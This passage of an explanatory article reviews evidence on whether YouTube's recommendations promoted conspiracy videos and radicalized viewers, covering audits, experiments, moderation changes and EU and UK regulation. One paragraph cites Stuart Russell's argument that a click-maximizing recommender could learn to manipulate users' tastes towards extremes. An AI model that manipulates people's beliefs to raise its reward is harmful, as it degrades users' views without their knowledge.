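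"A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos" offers three possible reasons for the rebound in conspiracy recommendations: uploaders learned to get around the system, YouTube replaced manual decisions with automated ones, or it relaxed its criteria because viewership or engagement fell. The study's data cannot distinguish between these.

A person who opened a conspiracy video was still more likely than others to be recommended another. The researchers call this a filter bubble, in which viewers are mostly recommended more of what they already watch. They found that it weakened during 2019, roughly in line with the overall fall in conspiracy recommendations. They add that YouTube no longer tended to recommend videos more conspiratorial than the one playing.

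Like Chaslot's 2016 data, these results leave out personalized recommendations, and the researchers do not know whether those improved at the same pace. The researchers also missed videos that disappeared before the program could analyse them, and they accept that what counts as a conspiracy theory is partly subjective. Chaslot had a stake in the subject, but a biased count would more likely have hidden the improvement.

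### Looser rules on removal

By March 2021, YouTube had extended the demotion to every country where it operates, according to its page on harmful content. Most of its later changes concern removing videos from the site, which is separate from demoting them.

On 9 December 2020 YouTube began removing new videos that claimed widespread fraud had changed the outcome of that year's US presidential election. It announced the change in *Supporting the 2020 U.S. election* (2020), where it also said that over 70% of recommendations on election subjects came from authoritative news sources. AlgoTransparency also noticed a shift since 2016 from independent YouTubers to established news channels, but thought YouTube still tended to promote polarizing material.

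YouTube ended the ban on 2 June 2023. In *An update on our approach to US election misinformation*, it explained that removing such claims could restrict political speech without meaningfully reducing real-world harm. It said it would keep giving authoritative sources prominence in search and recommendations.

In December 2024, YouTube gave its moderators looser instructions, which The New York Times uncovered in June 2025 in a report that The Star republished as *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025). A video that YouTube considers to be in the public interest can now stay up if as much as half of it breaks the rules, up from a quarter. YouTube's training material included the example of a video that falsely claimed Covid vaccines alter people's genes, which staff had left up because they judged that public interest outweighed the risk of harm. In December 2025,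 YouTube added a public-interest exception to several of its published guidelines (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*).

In September 2025, lawyers for YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told a congressional committee that creators YouTube had banned under its old Covid-19 and election rules could apply to return, according to CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*.

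None of these changes altered the demotion of borderline content, and YouTube does not appear to have announced any loosening of it by December 2026. *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content* (Romero, 2026) reports that an October 2026 change to recommendations dealt with copied material in Shorts, YouTube's short videos. But YouTube might recommend videos that it no longer removes, so more now depends on whether the classifier catches them. The 70% figure dates from 2019 and does not show how well the classifier works today.

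### What the law now requires

Chaslot complained mainly that YouTube would not disclose how often it had recommended a given video. The European Union's Digital Services Act addresses this in part, and AlgoTransparency says the European Commission consulted it during the drafting. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, including YouTube, to offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling, which is the use of personal data to predict what someone will like.

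Article 40 of the Digital Services Act goes furthest towards what Chaslot wanted. It lets approved researchers request a large platform's internal data to study risks to society in the EU. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025. In principle, a researcher could ask how many times YouTube recommended a particular conspiracy video, but platforms can object that a request would expose trade secrets, and enforcement is slow. In early 2026 the Commission was still investigating TikTok over researchers' access to data, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

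YouTube has faced questions about its recommendations under the act, but no ruling. In October 2024 the Commission asked YouTube how its recommender system was designed and how it worked (EUbusiness, *Brussels questions YouTube, Snapchat, TikTok on harmful content measures*, 2024). In March 2026 the campaign group EDRi (2026) complained to the Belgian regulator that YouTube steers people towards profiling and makes the option without profiling hard to find. If more people switched profiling off, their recommendations would look more like the ones Chaslot's program recorded.

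The act also requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do so for the "rabbit hole effect" of its main feed. The case concerns repeated videos about subjects such as sadness and body image, not conspiracy theories. But Isola (2026) argues in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that it has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

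In June 2026 the British government proposed a more direct intervention, which would require video platforms to make news from the BBC, other public service broadcasters and other trustworthy providers easy to find (*Plans for prominence of trusted news sources on social media*). The consultation closed on 31 August. Sood (2026) reports in *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm* that YouTube has warned it might have to recommend certain news channels over creators' videos. YouTube already promotes news sources that it considers authoritative, so the dispute is largely about who chooses them. The proposal might lead YouTube to rank conspiracy videos lower, but it would not reveal how often YouTube recommends them.

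## Do YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers?

The best-known version of the claim that YouTube radicalizes people appeared in The New York Times five weeks after the Guardian's article. In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, Tufekci (2018) wrote that after she watched videos of Trump rallies for an article in 2016, YouTube began to suggest and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. When she watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders on a new account, the suggestions moved towards left-wing conspiracy theories. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She called YouTube possibly "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century" and cited Chaslot's data as an early sign that she was right.

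Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used recommendations as an example in his 2019 book on AI safety, *Human Compatible*. He argued that a system built to maximize clicks can get more of them by changing its users than by learning what they like. People with predictable tastes are easier to please, and people with extreme views may be more predictable than others. The system would then push people towards extremes, even if no one intended it to.

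A system can only learn to change viewers' tastes if it is rewarded for clicks that come much later. The ranking score that Google's engineers published in 2016 estimated how much viewing would result from showing a video once, so it did not directly reward changing someone's tastes. Later versions may differ, and the feedback loop Chaslot described could have a similar effect without any such learning.

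Both arguments depend on three claims that need separate evidence: that chains of recommendations grow more extreme, that real viewers reach extreme videos by following those chains, and that watching those videos changes what people believe.

### Do chains of recommendations grow more extreme?

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) sorted political channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects, the "alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas while denying them, and the "alt-right" embraced them. Between May and July 2019, the researchers collected more than 2 million recommended videos and about 14,000 recommended channels, then simulated a viewer who clicks at random five times.

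About one in 25 simulated viewers who started from an alt-lite channel and followed recommended channels came across alt-right content. Among those who followed recommended videos instead, only about one in 2,000 did. Even that figure is probably too high, because the video simulation kept viewers within the channels in the study, while more than three-quarters of the real recommendations led elsewhere.

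In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) categorized nearly 800 political channels and traced the recommendations between them. They concluded that YouTube was "more likely to steer people away from extremist content" than towards it, as quoted in Reason's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024). However, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) report in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* that 16% of the paths Ledwich and Zaitsev mapped led from moderate channels to extreme ones.

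The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that Ledwich and Zaitsev had never logged in, so their data contained no users. "Whatever they measured, it's not radicalization," he wrote, as Tubefilter reported. They answered that they did not expect the system to treat logged-in and anonymous visitors very differently, and cited the YouTube developers' description of it, according to Quartz's *It's hard to know if YouTube's algorithm promotes radicalization*. This answer is weak, since the developers' 2016 paper describes a system that picks candidate videos largely from what a person has watched and searched for. McCann's *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”* suggests a fairer reading, that the results hold for new users with no viewing history.

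Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged that they had no data on personalized recommendations either. The two papers came to represent opposing sides of a public argument, but neither found that YouTube's video recommendations often led an anonymous visitor from milder political channels to the far right in 2019.

#### Accounts with a history

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, gave 100,000 test accounts, or sock puppets, a viewing history. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, from very left to very right. It then opened a starting video and followed the "up next" list for up to 20 steps. The researchers scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), based on the politics of the Twitter users who had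 shared them.

YouTube clearly responded to the training. The first video on the homepage was very right for 65.5% of the very-right puppets and very left for 58% of the very-left ones. But the recommendations showed little sign of growing steadily more extreme, a pattern closer to a filter bubble than a rabbit hole. The very-right videos that the very-right puppets encountered scored an average of 0.77 at the start of the trail and 0.79 at the end. The share of very-right videos jumped to 1.7 times its starting level at the first step and was about 1.4 times the starting level at the twentieth.

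The share of recommendations from channels on existing lists of problematic channels did rise, from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, before falling again. About 36% of the puppets were recommended at least one such channel. The lists are broad and include socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon and white nationalist ones. Many viewers could also be exposed over a long trail without any increase in the rate, since a constant 2% chance at each of 20 steps would expose a third of them at least once.

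In their 2022 preprint, Haroon and colleagues wrote that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". In the published version, they call the changes in ideological extremity small, which fits the numbers better.

YouTube objected that AlgoTransparency treated every recommendation as watched. The same objection applies here, because test accounts do not behave like people. An account that watches only very-right political videos and then always accepts the next recommended video shows what YouTube would offer a partisan who follows recommendations unusually closely.

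Megan Brown and her colleagues studied recommendations on real users' accounts. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes how they recruited 527 people in autumn 2020, gave each a random starting video, and told them always to click on the recommendation in a particular position, such as the third. A browser extension recorded 20 steps. The recommendations could therefore reflect each person's real history, but the person's choices during the experiment could not affect which videos came next.

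Liberals and conservatives saw slightly different videos, with much overlap. Fourteen people, about 3%, ended up in what the researchers defined as a rabbit hole, where recommendations were both very uniform and more liberal or conservative than 95% of all those recorded. This cut-off is relative, so it doesn't measure how extreme the videos were in absolute terms. Because the clicks were forced, the 3% is also not an estimate of how many people enter rabbit holes in daily life.

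The researchers found that recommendations drifted moderately to the right for everyone, and Haroon and colleagues also reported a right-wing bias. But *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, a later study using 360 trained bots, found the opposite lean. Researchers score political slant in different ways and start from different videos, so the direction of any overall lean in the US remains unsettled.

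On YouTube Shorts, recommendations may lead viewers away from politics altogether. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) followed recommendations from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election. Political videos became scarce in both sets, and entertainment dominated the South China Sea set from the first recommendation onwards. This is evidence against a rabbit hole for those two subjects. However, the study measured the videos' topics, not how extreme they were, and a viewer with a long history of watching conspiracy videos might get different recommendations.

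### How do real viewers reach extreme videos?

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also analysed 72 million comments, most of them written long before YouTube's 2019 changes. They identified people who in 2017 had commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos. Of those they could still track a year later, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, had commented on an alt-right video, compared with about 5% of people who had commented only on mainstream media channels. Roughly 40% of alt-right commenters in 2018 had once commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos.

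This is good evidence that many people moved from milder channels to more extreme ones, but it doesn't show how they got there. A recommendation, a guest appearance by one YouTuber on another's channel, or a link from a friend would all produce the same evidence.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, a 2021 University of Pennsylvania study by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. People's political tastes on YouTube closely matched their tastes elsewhere on the web. If recommendations were drawing them in, they should have consumed more radical politics on YouTube than on other sites. On average, their viewing also did not grow more radical over time or in longer sessions.

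Recommendations still accounted for a substantial share of views of extreme videos. Haroon and colleagues' preprint reports that in these records 8.5% of those views came from the homepage and 31.8% from recommendations beside other videos. The total, about 40%, is well below the 70% that YouTube gives for all viewing. The records include only the videos people opened, not the recommendations they ignored. The match between people's tastes on YouTube and on other sites is also ambiguous, because someone whose views were changed by YouTube might then look for similar material elsewhere.

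Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded the activity of 1,181 Americans in 2020, including the recommendations they saw, for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022). According to Thought Shrapnel's summary, *An end to rabbit hole radicalization?* (2023), only 6% watched videos from extremist channels, and most of those had subscribed to such channels. The viewing was concentrated among people who already scored high on resentment towards women and racial minorities, and they typically arrived through subscriptions or links on other websites. YouTube rarely recommended extremist channels to non-subscribers, who seldom clicked when it did.

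However, someone who subscribed to a channel in 2017 may have first found it through a recommendation, and Chen and colleagues could not see that far back. They also noted that resentful people who watched these channels received recommendations for more of the same.

Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*, found a similar pattern around the 2020 US presidential election. From 29 October to 8 December 2020, 361 YouTube users followed fixed clicking rules like those in Brown's other experiment. Each saw about 410 recommendations. The people most sceptical of the election's legitimacy saw about eight more videos on election fraud than the least sceptical did, a difference of roughly 2% of all the recommendations each person saw. Some of these videos endorsed Donald Trump's false claims and others reported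 them neutrally.

The sample was not representative, and the researchers could not separate the recommender's choices from the effect of subscriptions. They also did not test whether the videos changed anyone's mind. Still, the result suggests that recommendations can matter without leading anyone step by step to an extreme, because a system that recommends what people want will recommend fraud stories to the people most ready to believe them. Data collection ended the day before YouTube began removing new videos of this kind.

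#### Supply and demand

Haroon and colleagues outline a rival explanation from the political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips, who argue that some people already want extreme political videos and that YouTube gives publishers an easy way to reach them and earn money from them. On this view, the audience would find the videos even without the algorithm, and the recommender is one part of the market for them.

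This explanation fits the evidence on subscriptions and outside links better than the rabbit hole theory does. It does not excuse YouTube, which pays many of its creators and decides which channels to host. Brendan Nyhan, a co-author of the 2020 browsing study, told Reason (2022) that the role of algorithms seemed overstated, but that free hosting and subscriptions for extremist channels "are choices that the company has made".

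The effect of recommendations is also hard to separate from supply and demand. In the feedback loop Chaslot described, recommendations increase the supply of videos, so an experiment that treats the supply as fixed will miss this effect.

### Separating preferences from recommendations

When a person watches a far-right video that YouTube suggested, both the person's choice and YouTube's recommendation contributed. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to measure each contribution in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used viewing records from October 2021 to December 2022 and ran the bots in early 2023.

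1. Take 120 consecutive videos from a real person's history.
2. Have four bots, each logged in to its own account, watch the first 60. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
3. Let one bot, the control, continue with the next 60 videos that the person actually watched.
4. Let the others follow recommendations instead. One always takes the first video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the sidebar, and one picks at random from the homepage.
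5. Score every video for partisanship, and subtract the score of each recommendation-following bot from the control's.

Suppose the person's own videos average 0.20 on a scale where higher means further right, and the bot that follows the sidebar averages 0.12. The researchers call the difference of 0.08 "preference". A positive figure means the person's videos were more partisan than those the recommender alone would have supplied.

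The researchers ran this for 125 histories, 93 of them from heavy viewers of far-right videos. The estimated difference was positive under all three rules. It was 0.029 for the first sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage, compared with a standard deviation of 0.08 across videos. The difference was largest for users who watched the most far-right material and small for centrists. Recommendations did not grow more partisan over the 60 steps. In another experiment, bots switched from a far-right history to a moderate one. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

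This is the most direct test of what the recommender adds, and it suggests that by 2023 the system was pulling heavy partisans towards the centre. But the word "preference" is slightly too strong, because the control bot repeats what a real person watched, and that person was choosing partly from YouTube's recommendations. If YouTube offers ten videos and somebody picks the most extreme, the method attributes the whole difference to the person, even if they would never have found the video by themselves. The records also cover only desktop computers, and the researchers scored whole channels instead of individual videos.

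### Does watching change beliefs?

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments on it between 2021 and 2024, with almost 9,000 participants in total. The first experiment was about gun control and the others were about the minimum wage.

In the first three experiments, people watched a starting video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. Some people got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched, while others got three. Participants answered questions about the policy a week beforehand and again straight afterwards, and the researchers scored their answers on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

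The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Liberal videos made up 6 percentage points more of what liberals chose and 12 points less of what conservatives chose. The only detectable shifts in opinion came in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so a large immediate effect would have shown up.

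One extra like-minded video out of four is a mild treatment, and the average session lasted 23 minutes. The fourth experiment was a harsher test, in which participants could not choose their videos and watched a sequence that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The videos could persuade people, since moderates shifted somewhat depending on whether their sequence was liberal or conservative, but the increasingly extreme sequences had no detectable effect beyond that of the constant ones.

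The researchers studied opinions on the minimum wage, which are very different from belief in QAnon. For ethical reasons, they left out the subjects that worried Tufekci and Chaslot most, such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism. A 23-minute session also cannot show the effects of years of viewing.

Chandio and Nithyanand covered a longer period in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2025). They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking how far respondents would support illegal or violent action for their views on subjects such as abortion and vaccines. They then compared the viewing of 52 people who had become markedly more extreme with that of 286 whose views had stayed about the same.

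Viewers who became more extreme watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. The channels they favoured also produced angrier videos, and changes in what channels made tended to come before changes in what people watched. These findings give some support to the supply side of Munger and Phillips's account.

The study is weaker evidence that the videos changed anyone. People who are becoming angrier may seek out angry videos, and the group's exposure to anger and grievance fell over the year. The researchers also classified each person by the larger of their changes on two issues, which will produce an apparent rise on average even if nobody's views have changed. They recorded what people watched but not what YouTube recommended.

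### The years before 2019, and the few

Most of these data come from after January 2019, when YouTube began demoting borderline content. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid then recorded a fall in conspiracy recommendations. Finding no rabbit hole in 2020 or 2023 could mean that none ever existed or that YouTube had already removed it. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing the two explanations would require rebuilding the old YouTube, which they believe is impossible. Liu and colleagues partly addressed the problem by making recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, but they could not recreate the videos or the audience of 2016.

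The comments and the earlier browsing records reach back to 2016, but they show only what people did, while Chaslot's program recorded only what YouTube recommended. Testing Tufekci's claim about YouTube as it was when she used it would require both kinds of data for the same viewers in that period, and nobody outside the company has them.

Small average effects can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose that 1% of viewers moved halfway across Liu and colleagues' opinion scale and the rest did not move. The average shift would be 0.005, a quarter of the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect, but on a site with billions of users, 1% is tens of millions of people.

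The New York Times journalist Kevin Roose told the story of Caleb Cain, who described falling into an "alt-right rabbit hole" on YouTube. One such account can show that this happens, but not how often, or whether Cain would have found the same ideas elsewhere. Larger experiments may not settle the question either. Liu and colleagues struggled to recruit enough people for theirs, and think smaller effects may always be difficult to identify under controlled conditions. Narayanan thinks YouTube could study radicalization internally, "but only in a very limited way".
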